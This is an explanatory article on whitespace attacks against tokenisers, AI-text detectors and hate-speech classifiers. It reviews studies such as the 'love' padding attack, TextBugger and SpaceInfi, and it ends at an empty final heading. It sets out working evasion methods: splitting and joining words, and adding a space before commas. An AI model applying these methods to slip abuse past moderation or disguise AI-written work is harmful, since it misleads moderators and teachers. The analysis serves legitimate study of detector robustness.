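# Whitespace attacks on language models and AI-text detectors

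## How models and detectors read spaces and line breaks

A whitespace attack changes the spaces, line breaks or indentation of a text in a way that leaves the words legible to a person but alters how a program processes them. The targets are language models and two kinds of filter that people build from them. AI-text detectors estimate whether a language model wrote a text, and moderation classifiers label text as harmful or acceptable. Researchers have published such attacks since at least 2018, first against hate-speech filters and later against detectors and chat models. The attacks work because other software first cuts the text into numbered units, and a gap that a reader would hardly notice can change which numbers the program receives.

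### The characters

Whitespace characters leave a gap and print nothing. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has 25 of them. Most are fixed-width spaces that few people outside typesetting use, but four appear regularly in ordinary text. The zero-width space belongs with those four, although Unicode does not classify it as whitespace.

| Character | Unicode number | Effect on the page | White space in Unicode? |
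|---|---|---|---|
| Space | U+0020 | A gap within the line | Yes |
| Tab | U+0009 | A wider gap, often at the start of a line | Yes |
| Line break | U+000A | Starts a new line; two in a row leave a blank line | Yes |
| Non-breaking space | U+00A0 | Looks like a space, but the line cannot break there | Yes |
| Zero-width space | U+200B | Nothing visible; permits a line break | No |

Spaces and tabs make horizontal space, line breaks make vertical space, and attackers have used both.

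The zero-width space marks where a line may break in scripts that do not put gaps between words. Diesel's *Struct WhiteSpace*, a documentation page for programmers, shows a standard test for white space that accepts the non-breaking space but rejects the zero-width space. Python's test for space characters also rejects it. In a 2010 thread on Python's bug tracker, a participant pointed to Unicode 4.0.1, which had moved the character to a different category. A cleaning routine that removes only what Unicode classifies as white space will therefore leave zero-width spaces in place.

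### From text to tokens

A language model receives text as numbers rather than letters. A program called the tokeniser splits the text into tokens, looks up each one in a fixed vocabulary and passes its number, or id, to the model. If two strings look alike but have different ids, the model must learn any connection between them from its training data.

Most current tokenisers split text into subwords, units between a letter and a word in size. Common words get their own token and rare words are split into pieces. *Tokenization algorithms*, documentation from Hugging Face, a company that maintains widely used software for language models, gives the example of "annoyingly", which might become "annoying" and "ly", or "annoy", "ing" and "ly", depending on the vocabulary. The most popular method, byte pair encoding, starts from single characters, merges the pair of neighbours that occurs most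 often in the training text into a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. In Hugging Face's toy example, the words "hug", "pug" and "hugs" occur 20 times in total, so "u" and "g" merge first. Llama, Gemma and Qwen2, three families of chat models, use this method. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that many text classifiers still build on, uses a related method called WordPiece, which takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of a word, then does the same with the remainder.

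Two steps before tokenisation determine what happens to whitespace. Normalisation rewrites the input into a standard form. Pre-tokenisation then divides it into word-like chunks, and no token can span two chunks. A space typed into the middle of a word usually splits it into two chunks, so the tokeniser has to encode each part separately.

Tokenisers differ considerably in how they treat repeated spaces. Hugging Face's *Normalization and pre-tokenization* compares three of them on the sentence "Hello, how are  you?", which has two spaces before "you". BERT's tokeniser and that of T5, another Google model, produce the same chunks as they would for a single space. The tokeniser of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, keeps the extra space as a separate chunk and attaches each of the other spaces to the word that follows.

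BERT's text cleaning affects more than double spaces. The code in Docs.rs' *tokenizers 0.22.2* turns tabs, line breaks and non-breaking spaces into ordinary spaces, and deletes control and format characters, including the zero-width space. Apache OpenNLP's *Class BertTokenizer* documents a separate implementation that also reduces all whitespace to single spaces. The model therefore receives the same input whether a text has blank lines between its paragraphs or is written as one block. BERT's tokeniser also makes every punctuation mark a separate token, so a comma gets the same id with or without a space in front of it.

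RoBERTa, a retrained and improved version of BERT, uses GPT-2's tokeniser instead of BERT's. According to Hugging Face's *RoBERTa*, this tokeniser treats spaces as parts of tokens, so "Hello" has the id 31414 at the very start of a text but 20920 after a space. Similarly, *Evade ChatGPT Detectors via a Single Space* (Cai and Cui, 2023) reports that a comma changes from token 6 to token 2156 when a space precedes it. GPT-2's design also relies on a byte-level step, described in Hugging Face's *Normalizers*, that converts every possible byte into a visible stand-in symbol, so line breaks and zero-width spaces are preserved.

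Gow-Smith, Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues at the University of Sheffield criticise tokens that include spaces because they lead tokenisers to represent equivalent strings differently depending on their position in a word. They suspect that this makes complex words harder for models to handle, and they experimented with a tokeniser that always treats a space as a separate token.

Discarding whitespace, as BERT does, defends against some attacks, but it does not suit every model. Python uses indentation to mark which lines of a program belong together, so a model that reads and writes code needs the spaces that BERT discards. The cleaning also leaves an attacker many options. It removes a zero-width space from inside a word, which restores the word, but it keeps an ordinary space in the same place because nothing distinguishes it from a legitimate gap between two words. It turns a word written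 as a column, one letter to a line, into a row of single letters. Collapsing repeated spaces into one, a simpler rule that Hugging Face also documents, would leave a lone space before a comma untouched.

### Two kinds of AI-text detector

Some detectors score a text by its perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts it. For a text *W* of *N* words, Cai and Cui give the formula as

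$$\text{Perplexity}(W) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} 2^{-\frac{1}{N}\log_2 p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})}$$

where *p* is the probability that the model assigned to each word, given the words before it. In practice the units are tokens. The formula amounts to multiplying all the probabilities together, taking the *N*th root and turning the result upside down. If the model gave each of four tokens a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. If one of the four had a probability of only one in a thousand, it is about 9.5.

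Language models write by choosing probable tokens, so their text tends to have low perplexity, and a detector of this type labels a text AI-written when its perplexity falls below some threshold. An improbable token raises the perplexity and makes the text more likely to pass as human, but the effect is smaller in a longer text. In a text of 200 tokens, one token with a probability of one in a thousand, among others with a probability of one half, would raise the perplexity only from 2 to about 2.06. How much an attacker gains from a single odd space therefore depends on the length of the text, how small the probability becomes, and whether the scoring model's tokeniser keeps the space. The 2023 version of GPTZero, a commercial detector, combined perplexity with "burstiness", the amount by which perplexity varies. Other methods use different statistics from a language model, such as the distribution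 of words.

The alternative is to train a classifier on texts by people and texts by language models until it can separate the two. The HelloSimpleAI detector that Cai and Cui tested is a RoBERTa model trained in this way. OpenAI also built detectors on RoBERTa, and Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.tokenization_roberta* shows that they load RoBERTa's own vocabulary files. Such a detector inherits RoBERTa's treatment of spaces, whether or not its developers considered it. Developers also don't specify which features the classifier uses, so if unusual spacing is more common in the human texts, the classifier can learn to treat it as evidence of human authorship.

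Moderation classifiers are built like trained detectors, but they learn from examples labelled "harmful" and "acceptable" instead of "AI" and "human". A detector weighs features spread over a whole text, so an attacker can make the change almost anywhere, whereas a verdict of hate speech can depend on one or two words, which makes the inside of those words the obvious place to attack. Some operators now moderate with a general chat model that has the rules in its prompt. That model also receives tokens, but it has usually seen far more misspelt and oddly spaced text than a small classifier has.

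### What an attacker knows and wants

In black-box access, the attacker sees a system's outputs but not its weights or code. If a website returns a score such as "87% AI", the attacker can try one change after another and keep those that lower it. A platform that silently deletes a post reveals only a yes or no, and may suspend the account after a few attempts. With full access, usually called white-box, the attacker can calculate from the weights which change will move the output most. Many research detectors are free to download, so an attacker can also build the attack on a public model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the private one. Cai and Cui's attack requires no knowledge of the detector's internals and no trial runs. Their paper applies the two terms to types of detector instead, using "white-box" for those that work from statistics such as perplexity and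 "black-box" for trained classifiers.

Attackers also differ in who has to be able to read the result. A student handing in an AI-written essay needs it to look unchanged, because a teacher will read it after a detector has scanned it. One stray space may pass for a typing error, and a zero-width space is invisible. Someone posting abuse can be much less careful, because readers only have to recognise the word. A split or vertical spelling will do even when it is obviously meant to get round a filter. An attack on a chat model may have no human reader, but the model must still be able to interpret the request, which limits how far the attacker can break up the text.

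The altered characters also have to reach the model or detector. Web browsers normally show a run of ordinary spaces as one, and many online forms remove spaces from the start and end of what a user types. Researchers mostly pass text straight to a model, so their results come from systems without these steps.

### Measuring success

The evasion rate is the share of AI-written texts that a detector labels as human. It needs a baseline because detectors also miss unaltered texts. If the evasion rate was 55% before an attack and 60% after it, the attack had little effect. Attack success rate is a broader measure, the share of attempts that produce the outcome the attacker wants, such as an undetected insult or an answer that a chat model would otherwise have refused. This rate depends on what counts as an attempt. A researcher who allows ten tries per text and counts any success will report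 a higher rate than one who allows a single try.

The corresponding risk for a detector is a false positive. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that a detector flags as AI-written, or the share of harmless texts that a moderation classifier flags as harmful. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can be high even when the false positive rate is too. Suppose a language model wrote 100 of 1,000 essays. A detector that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other 900 is right 90% of the time, but half of the 180 students whose essays it flags are innocent. A program that labeled every essay human-written would be equally accurate without catching any of the AI-written ones. If the detector's false positive rate were 1%, it would wrongly flag nine essays instead of 90.

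A developer can make almost any detector harder to evade by changing its threshold, but the detector will then flag more human work as AI-written. In the extreme case, it flags every text and nobody evades it. An evasion rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false positive rate at the same threshold. Cai and Cui tested only AI-written texts, so they have no false positive rate to report, and the "accuracy" in some of their comparisons is the share of AI-written texts that the detector caught.

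Adversarial training, a defence that adds attacked examples to the training data, may teach a classifier to treat unusual spacing as a sign of AI text. But people also produce unusual spacing for innocent reasons. Some typists put two spaces after a full stop, French typography sets a space before a question mark, and text copied from a PDF often has line breaks in the middle of sentences. Testing a defence only on attacked texts doesn't show how many of these writers it would flag.

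## Splitting and joining words to evade hate-speech filters

Spammers were putting spaces inside words more than twenty years ago. Graham-Cumming's *The Spammer's Compendium* (2003) lists the tricks he met while writing POPFile, a free program that sorts email by the words in it. Some spammers typed "M O R T G A G E", which people can read easily but a program that splits text at spaces treats as eight separate letters. POPFile dealt with this by merging letters that had the same character between them. A more elaborate trick, which Graham-Cumming labelled "dastardly", cut the message into vertical strips and placed each in a column of a borderless table. The columns lined up into ordinary sentences on the screen, but a filter reading the underlying code found only fragments of words. *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (Wittel and Wu) classes word splitting and such layout tricks as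 tokenisation attacks.

Hate-speech filters had the same weakness. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, rebuilt seven hate-speech classifiers from four earlier papers and tested each against six changes to the input text, all simple enough to automate. Two changed only the spaces, and an attacker can use them without knowing the classifier's weights or testing inputs on it first.

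### What the classifier receives

Five of the seven classifiers were word-based, meaning that they had a fixed vocabulary taken from their training data and replaced any word outside it with the same placeholder, "unknown". The first attack splits each content word at a random point. "My neighbour baked excellent bread" might become "My neig hbour ba ked exce llent br ead", and if none of the fragments is in the vocabulary, the classifier receives "my" followed by eight unknowns. The second attack removes every space, which turns the same sentence into "Myneighbourbakedexcellentbread", a single unknown word. Any other message, friendly or hateful, also becomes a single unknown word, so the result depends entirely on what the classifier has learned about the placeholder.

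One of the classifiers had learned to associate the placeholder with harmless text. It had seemed unusually good at telling hateful tweets from merely offensive ones because it put 89% of the offensive ones in the non-hateful class. It did so because many of their words were missing from its small vocabulary. Gröndahl and colleagues found that the missing words made up, on average, over 40% of each of those tweets.

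The other two classifiers were character-based. They worked from strings of one to five characters, so they didn't need to recognise whole words. "Excellent" contains seven three-letter strings, and five of them remain when a space splits it into "exce llent".

### Scores before and after

The character-based classifiers were trained on comments on Wikipedia edits, 13,590 with personal attacks and 102,274 without. The word-based ones were trained on tweets. Dataset T1 has 1,430 hateful tweets, 19,190 that are offensive but not hateful, and 4,163 ordinary ones. T1* merges the offensive and ordinary tweets into one class. T2 has 5,013 racist or sexist tweets and 10,796 others. T3, which is about refugees and Muslims, has 414 hateful tweets and 2,021 others.

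Gröndahl and colleagues reported F1 scores for the hateful class. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is the share of flagged texts that are hateful and recall *R* is the share of hateful texts that the classifier flags. It ranges from 0, when the classifier catches no hateful texts, to 1, when it makes no errors. The researchers altered only the hateful texts in the test sets, so a drop in F1 under attack means that more hateful texts got past the classifier.

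| Classifier | Data | Unaltered | Spaces inserted | Inserted, after adversarial training | Spaces removed | Removed, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, characters | Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Small neural network, characters | Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Logistic regression, words | T1 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
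| CNN+GRU, words | T1* | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CNN+GRU, words | T2 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CNN+GRU, words | T3 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LSTM, words | T2 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The CNN+GRU and LSTM, types of neural network that were standard for text at the time, did no better against removed spaces than logistic regression, because all of them received the same single placeholder. Inserted spaces did less damage, but the amount depended heavily on the training data. The CNN+GRU kept a score of 0.43 on T2 but only 0.08 on T3.

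Inserting spaces had no effect on the character-based classifiers, but removing spaces lowered both scores by about 0.2. Gröndahl and colleagues suggest that the classifier uses strings containing a space to detect where words begin and end. Inserting a space leaves the real word boundaries in place, whereas removing all spaces destroys every such string.

The researchers attacked the character-based classifiers only on Wikipedia comments, which are about four times as long as the tweets on average, and the word-based ones only on tweets, so some of the gap under inserted spaces may come from the data. Different data probably wouldn't have helped a word-based classifier when spaces were removed, because the input would still have been one unknown word. Character-based models also lost little performance on unaltered text. When the researchers trained every two-class model on each dataset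 in turn, character-based logistic regression scored about as well as or better than the neural networks on three of the four datasets, and trailed the CNN+GRU by 0.07 on T1*.

### Training on split words

To defend against inserted spaces, Gröndahl and colleagues doubled the training data by adding a randomly split copy of every text, so that fragments such as "exce" and "llent" would enter the vocabulary with the right associations. They expected limited success, because a word of *n* letters can split in *n* − 1 places and the possibilities multiply across a sentence. The four content words in the bread sentence can split in 8 × 4 × 8 × 4 = 1,024 ways.

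The defence worked rather well, bringing the word-based classifiers back to within 0.06 to 0.10 of their original scores. One likely reason is that a classifier needs only a few telling fragments, so its training data doesn't have to include the whole sentence split the same way. A nine-letter word split in two can produce only 16 fragments. The character-based classifiers, which had not needed the defence, lost 0.04.

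The researchers considered the method nearly useless for defending word-based models against removed spaces, and the scores of 0.00 to 0.02 support this view. Removing the spaces from a training comment adds one very long word to the vocabulary, which can help only if somebody posts exactly the same comment again.

A simpler defence for character-based classifiers is to delete all spaces from both the training data and the incoming text. Adding or removing spaces then has no effect, because every version becomes the same string. Classification scores fell by at most 0.03. A word-based classifier cannot use this defence, because deleting the spaces would have the same effect as the attack.

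### Adding "love"

Removing spaces is risky for the attacker, because a classifier might have learned to treat an unknown word as hateful. Gröndahl and colleagues therefore also added one friendly word. The bread sentence would become "Myneighbourbakedexcellentbread love", which a word-based classifier would process as one unknown word and one known word that it presumably associates with harmless text.

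All five word-based classifiers scored 0.01 or below. Removing the spaces had already brought them that low, so adding the word had no measurable further effect, though it made the outcome less dependent on the placeholder. The character-based classifiers fell from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55, hardly lower than when only the spaces were removed. Appending 10 to 50 common English words without changing the spacing lowered their scores more, to 0.48 and 0.50.

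Spammers had used the same kind of padding. Wittel and Wu made 1,000 random variations of a short spam message, each with 100 common words added. The SpamBayes filter passed 943 as legitimate and marked the other 57 as unsure, while a second filter, CRM114, let none through. Gröndahl and colleagues trace the problem to classifiers weighing everything in a text, even though one hateful sentence makes a message hateful no matter how much pleasant material surrounds it. They suggest looking only for signs of hate, as older keyword filters did.

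The researchers also tried the combined attack on Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores the toxicity of comments from 0 to 1. Their nine test sentences came from Hosseini and colleagues, who had fooled Perspective in 2017 with misspellings, punctuation and spaces. Google had evidently updated the system since, because most of the old alterations now scored above 0.5. Removing the spaces and adding "love" lowered the nine sentences' scores from 0.88–0.99 to 0.15–0.37. Perspective called comments scoring below 0.40 unlikely to be toxic. Nine sentences is a small sample, and the researchers give no scores for removing the spaces alone, so it is unknown how much "love" contributed. They also assumed, without testing human readers, that people can read a long joined message without much trouble, which is plausible for short posts.

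### One edit among five

*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) used an inserted space more sparingly. Its program ranks words by deleting each in turn and recording how far the classifier's confidence drops. Starting with the most important word, it tries five edits: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, substituting a similar-looking or neighbouring character, and replacing the word with one of similar meaning. It keeps the edit that lowers confidence most, then moves on to the next word until the classifier's verdict changes. This black-box version needs a score from the classifier after every attempt. Choosing the words carefully is essential, since altering a random 10% of words changed fewer than 3% of verdicts.

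The program inserts a space only into words of fewer than six letters, because a longer word might split into two real ones. (The paper's own illustrations, such as "f oolish", break this rule.) When attacking Microsoft and Amazon services that judge whether a film review is positive, the program chose the inserted space more often than any other edit, and the attack as a whole succeeded every time on one set of reviews. On toxic comments, which are closer to hate speech, it chose character substitution most often against all five systems. The attack's overall success rate on these comments ranged from 58.2% to 82.1%, and was 60.1% against Perspective. These figures combine all five edits, so they are weak evidence of how well the space works on its own.

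Unlike Gröndahl and colleagues, Li and colleagues tested their texts on people. Participants labelled 94.9% of the altered texts correctly, against 95.5% of the originals. But the inserted space was the edit they spotted most easily, and on the film reviews a spelling checker corrected it more often than any other edit. The checker cut the attack's success rate against Perspective to 35.6%. Adversarial training helped more. On classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves, it cut the success rate on toxic comments from between 82.5% and 94.8% to between 11.0% and 27.6%. Li and colleagues point out that this training requires examples of the attack, which real attackers seldom publish.

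### After subword tokenisation

The attack that joined words together depended on the placeholder for unknown words, which subword tokenisers have largely eliminated. These tokenisers split a joined message into pieces, some of which may still be informative, but a space inserted into a word still separates its two halves.

Two sets of tests from 2020 fit this expectation. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote 3,728 short test messages, each aimed at a particular weakness, and ran them on two BERT classifiers and two commercial systems. The BERT classifier trained on the tweets in T1 caught 75.5% of all the hateful messages, 68.1% of those in which two words ran together, and only 43.9% of those in which a word had spaces between its letters. The other BERT classifier caught 65.5%, 51.1% and 37.6%. Perspective, one of the commercial systems, did better, catching 89.5%,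 80.1% and 74.0%.

In *From Hero to Zéroe*, Eger and Benz (2020) found the same order with RoBERTa on toxic comments. At the heaviest setting, joining words lowered the model's performance, measured as a percentage of its original level, by about 10 points, while inserting symbols inside words lowered it by 30. A space was only one of the many symbols their program could insert.

These attacks differed from those of 2018, when removing spaces did the most damage, so the apparent reversal may not be a real one. Röttger and colleagues removed only some of the spaces in a message, and Eger and Benz limited the joining to avoid very long words. *HateCheck* also put spaces between all the letters of a word, whereas Gröndahl and colleagues had put one space in each word. The tests therefore show that subword models cope with some joined words, but not how they would handle a message with no spaces.

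Google later moved Perspective toward what Gröndahl and colleagues had recommended. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a replacement model that reads bytes directly instead of using a fixed set of tokens, and reports that it outperformed strong baselines on tests that included disguised but readable text. *All You Need is "Leet"* (Kahu and Ahuja, 2025) reports that its best alteration got 86.8% of hateful texts past detection. The trials included removing every space and putting zero-width spaces inside the most toxic word. However, the paper describes a version of Perspective that still relied on word vectors, so the result probably concerns the older system. Jigsaw will close Perspective after 31 December 2026, according to the API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

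General-purpose language models can also detect hate speech when a prompt gives them a definition of it. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports results for three models from before 2025 on the *HateCheck* messages, averaged over several definitions. On words with added spaces, Llama 3 made errors in 7.8% of cases, Flan-T5 in 24.8% and Mistral in 33.0%. All three did better than the BERT classifiers of 2020, which had missed more than half. But Llama 3 also misjudged 93.8% of the messages that quote hate speech to condemn it, so some of its success with spaced-out words may reflect a tendency to label messages hateful.

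## A single space before a comma

Cai and Cui found in 2023 that adding one space before a comma could get ChatGPT's answers past two public AI-text detectors. Their method, SpaceInfi (short for "space infiltration"), puts a space before a random comma in each paragraph, so that "charge," becomes "charge ,". They thought most readers would not notice the change, though they did not test this on people. Participants in the *TextBugger* study spotted spaces inside words fairly easily, but a space before a comma is probably easier to miss.

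### Four sets of answers and three detectors

Cai and Cui used AI-written answers to four sets of questions. They drew 100 instructions at random from Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 that a language model generated from 175 examples. Vicuna-eval has 80 questions in nine categories, including writing, roleplay, maths and coding. WizardLM-eval has 218 harder questions, on tasks such as debugging code and academic writing. GPT-3.5 answered these three sets. For the fourth, Alpaca-GPT4, they used GPT-4 answers that other researchers had published.

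Of the detectors they considered, three were publicly available, and they tested these on 16 June 2023. By their account, GPTZero relied at the time on perplexity and burstiness. HelloSimpleAI was a RoBERTa classifier trained on human and ChatGPT answers. MPU ("multiscale positive-unlabeled") was designed to do better on short texts such as tweets and reviews.

About 20% of the unaltered answers passed GPTZero and HelloSimpleAI as human. SpaceInfi raised this rate to nearly 100% on all four sets, so GPT-4's answers were no harder to disguise than GPT-3.5's. The paper's introduction gives a slightly different baseline, with the two detectors catching 60% to 80% of unaltered answers, but the effect is very large either way. The attack failed against MPU.

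Cai and Cui also tried to get past the detectors by changing the prompt. Asking ChatGPT to answer like a human and avoid detection did not raise the evasion rate, and in most cases lowered it. Asking for colloquial language made little difference. Slang and Shakespearean English worked better, but the researchers considered both almost unacceptable in real life. In *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?*, the paper that introduced HelloSimpleAI, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had already warned that a prompt asking for Shakespeare might bypass their detectors.

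The paper prints ChatGPT's answers to one request, to describe the colour pink, with the three verdicts on each:

| Prompt or change | GPTZero | HelloSimpleAI | MPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | AI | AI | AI |
| Answer like a human and avoid detection | Human | AI | AI |
| Colloquial style | AI | AI | AI |
| Slang | Tie | AI | AI |
| Shakespearean style | Human | Human | Human |
| SpaceInfi | Human | Human | AI |

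The answer altered by SpaceInfi still began "As an AI language model", but two detectors labelled it human. Cai and Cui concluded that detectors make little use of meaning or style and depend on subtle formal differences such as an extra space. That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because all three detectors accepted the Shakespearean answer as human, so style evidently had some influence on them, and MPU still recognised AI-written text with the added space. The example does show that, for two detectors, one space outweighed a phrase that almost no human author would use.

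### Token mutation

Cai and Cui attribute the result on HelloSimpleAI to "token mutation", a barely visible change that replaces one token with another. RoBERTa's tokeniser converts "Hello, world!" into the ids 0, 31414, 6, 232, 328, 2, where 0 and 2 mark the start and end of the text. Adding a space before the comma changes only the third id, from 6 to 2156, but the model has a separate internal representation for each token, learned from the texts in which that token occurs.

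The researchers list eleven more characters whose id changes in the same way. A full stop goes from 4 to 479, a question mark from 116 to 17487 and an exclamation mark from 328 to 27785. They tried two of the eleven, and also a doubled space, against HelloSimpleAI on the Vicuna-eval answers:

| Change | Id before | Id after | AI texts caught before | AI texts caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space before a colon | 35 | 4832 | 81.3% | 9.4% |
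| Space before an apostrophe | 108 | 128 | 81.0% | 33.4% |
| Doubled space between words | None | 1437 | 80.8% | 9.6% |

The apostrophe was the least effective of the three. This may be because the same character also serves as a single quotation mark, which normally follows a space when it opens a quotation. Token 128 would then be much less unusual for the classifier than token 4832.

Cai and Cui consider it important that the original comma token disappears from the text. It does disappear from "Hello, world!", which has a single comma, but not from an ordinary paragraph. The answer about pink has nine commas, and eight of them were still token 6 after the attack. The classifier was therefore almost certainly responding to the presence of token 2156, not the absence of token 6.

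Token mutation also doesn't explain why the classifier mistakes AI-written text for human writing. An unfamiliar token could just as well have made it more confident that the text was AI-written. Cai and Cui note that token 2156 is unusual, particularly in AI-written text, but a classifier will treat an unusual token as a sign of human authorship only if it learned that association from its training data.

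### Spaces in the training data

HelloSimpleAI's developers trained it on the Human ChatGPT Comparison Corpus (HC3), whose English part contains 58,546 human answers and 26,903 ChatGPT answers to 24,322 questions. Guo and colleagues took most of the human answers from existing datasets. About 88% of the human answers (51,336) came from ELI5, a dataset of explanations that Reddit users had written for one another. The researchers collected new answers from ChatGPT by entering the questions on its website. Any formatting oddity in the older datasets would therefore appear only in the human answers.

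*Multiscale Positive-Unlabeled Detection of AI-Generated Texts* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which introduced MPU, reported that the human answers in English had extra spaces before punctuation marks and ChatGPT's did not. One of the human sentences printed in the paper contains token 2156, the same token that SpaceInfi inserts. Most of the human texts also contained token 479, the full stop with a space before it.

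To test how well the spaces alone identify human text, Tian and colleagues wrote a rule that labels a text human if and only if it contains token 479. On HC3's single-sentence test set, the rule reached an F1 score of 82.12%. If no ChatGPT sentence contains the token, this score means that the rule found about 70% of the human sentences. Tian and colleagues point out that the rule did better than the RoBERTa classifier for which Guo and colleagues had reported 81.89%. The comparison somewhat favors the rule, because that classifier had been trained only on whole answers. A version trained on single sentences scored 98.43%.

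Guo and colleagues had checked for a different shortcut. They deleted every sentence containing words typical of one side, such as "Nope" for humans or "AI assistant" for ChatGPT, then retrained and retested the classifier. Its F1 score on whole answers fell only from 99.82% to 99.79%, and they concluded that such words did not affect it. But they don't mention cleaning up the spaces, and a classifier that can use the spacing could score well without those words. It scored 100% on the Reddit answers and above 96% on each of the four other sources, so it had probably learned more than the spacing, unless the same spaces appeared in all of them.

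This suggests a simpler explanation for the attack on HelloSimpleAI. In the training data, token 2156 appeared in human answers and rarely or never in ChatGPT's, so the classifier learned to treat it as evidence of a human author. SpaceInfi adds that evidence to AI-written text. The colon result fits this explanation well, but the doubled-space result fits less well, because Tian and colleagues describe only spaces before punctuation. Perhaps the human answers also contained doubled spaces, or perhaps the classifier learned to associate irregular spacing in general with human authors.

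If this explanation is right, the problem affects innocent writers as well as cheats. Most people do not put spaces before commas and full stops, so a classifier that treats those spaces as a sign of human writing might wrongly flag carefully punctuated essays more often. Cai and Cui's experiment included no human texts, so it could not measure the size of this effect.

### Why MPU resisted

MPU is a useful comparison with HelloSimpleAI because Tian and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa on HC3, with the same batch size and learning rate. Both systems use RoBERTa's tokeniser, which gives a spaced comma the id 2156, so token mutation should have affected both.

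One difference is that Tian and colleagues removed the extra spaces before training. Their published training commands turn on a cleaning step, and according to the accompanying notes, both the training and validation scripts include it. They created the code repository on 2 June 2023, two weeks before Cai and Cui ran their tests. They probably trained the public detector in the same way, although Cai and Cui do not confirm which version they used. A classifier that never saw token 2156 in human text during training would have little basis for treating it as a sign of human writing. The public detector may also have removed the extra spaces from users' text before passing it to the model.

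Besides cleaning, MPU also differed in how it handled short texts. Its developers reasoned that a very short AI-written sentence can be practically identical to a human one. Asked for the date of American Independence Day, both a person and ChatGPT may well reply that it is celebrated on July 4th. Labelling one reply "human" and the other "AI" would give the classifier contradictory labels for the same text. The developers therefore treated short AI-written texts as partly unlabelled, and gave the label less weight the shorter the text was. To produce more short examples, they also deleted sentences at random from the training answers, each with a probability of 25%. This training might have made the classifier less dependent on any single token. The developers tested the effects of these two components separately, but did not test the effect of cleaning.

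Tian and colleagues' attempts to reproduce earlier results offer some indirect evidence. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, a standard RoBERTa classifier trained on whole English answers scored 81.89% on single sentences. When Tian and colleagues repeated the experiment, the classifier averaged only 58.60%. On the Chinese part of HC3, for which they report no spacing problem, the two scores were almost the same, at 83.64% and 83.07%.

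GLTR's results show a similar pattern. GLTR checks how highly GPT-2 ranks each token among its predictions, so a stray space before a full stop should affect it. Its score on English sentences fell from 71.58% in the original experiment to 40.19% in the repeat, while its score on Chinese sentences rose slightly, from 44.02% to 49.94%.

If Tian and colleagues cleaned the English texts in all these runs, as their notes suggest, much of the original performance on single sentences probably came from the spaces. They do not draw this conclusion, and their three English RoBERTa runs varied by around 10 points, so other differences in training may have contributed. A direct test would train two otherwise identical classifiers, one on the original HC3 and one on a cleaned copy, and attack both with SpaceInfi, but neither team did this. On the existing evidence, HC3's spacing is the most plausible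 reason for HelloSimpleAI's failure. Token mutation describes how the added space changes the classifier's input, but MPU's resistance suggests that this change alone is not enough to cause the failure.

### How far one comma can raise perplexity

Cai and Cui use perplexity to explain the effect on GPTZero. They argue that AI-written text is always well formed, so the probability of a comma following a stray space tends to zero. Because perplexity includes the inverse of that probability, it becomes very high.

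If the probability really were zero, perplexity would be infinite however long the text was. For any probability above zero, length matters a great deal. When one token's probability changes in a text of *N* tokens and the others stay the same, perplexity changes by the factor

$$\frac{\text{Perplexity after}}{\text{Perplexity before}} = \left(\frac{p_{\text{before}}}{p_{\text{after}}}\right)^{1/N}$$

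Suppose a model gives an ordinary comma a probability of 0.2 and a spaced comma a probability of one in a million. The ratio of the two probabilities is 200,000. In a text of 100 tokens, the added space multiplies perplexity by the hundredth root of 200,000, or about 1.13, which is a 13% rise. Perplexity rises by about 84% in a text of 20 tokens, and by only 2.5% in one of 500.

To double the perplexity of the 100-token text, the probability would have to fall to about 1.6 × 10⁻³¹, which is implausibly low for a common typing error. Language models are trained on web text that includes plenty of careless typing and badly converted documents, so they probably treat a spaced comma as unlikely but not close to impossible.

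A single space has less effect on perplexity in a longer text, and SpaceInfi partly offsets this by adding one to every paragraph. A 500-token text with five paragraphs gets five spaces, and if each has the same effect as before, perplexity again rises by 13%.

Another problem with the explanation is that Cai and Cui calculate the probability of a comma given a preceding space, which assumes that the scoring model treats the two as separate tokens. In their own RoBERTa example, the space and comma are combined in token 2156. With such a tokeniser, the relevant probability is that of the combined token following "charge". A tokeniser that separated them would add a token to the text, and the model would have to predict both the stray space and the comma. The general conclusion is the same either way, because the formula still averages the surprise over the whole text.

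A 13% rise in perplexity would be enough to evade GPTZero only for texts that were already just below the threshold. For this to explain why the evasion rate went from about 20% to nearly 100%, almost every text that GPTZero had previously caught would need to have been that close. This seems unlikely for answers that ranged from roleplay to computer code.

Burstiness may explain some of the difference, although Cai and Cui don't include it in their explanation. If a detector scores each sentence separately, a spaced comma could raise the perplexity of one 20-token sentence by 84% and leave its neighbours unchanged. Perplexity would then vary much more from sentence to sentence, which GPTZero's method treated as a sign of human writing. This is only a guess, because the paper gives neither GPTZero's formula nor its threshold.

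HC3's spaces also complicate the evidence that people write less predictably than ChatGPT. Guo and colleagues used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of both sets of answers and found that it was higher for the human answers, with a long tail of very high values. They attributed this to the variety of human expression, such as metaphors and unusual word choices. That is probably true in part, but GPT-2's tokeniser preserves a space before a full stop, and many of the human answers had one in every sentence, so the spaces are likely to account for some of the difference. A developer who used these answers to choose a perplexity threshold would set it too high for normally punctuated human text.

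### GPTZero and HC3 since 2023

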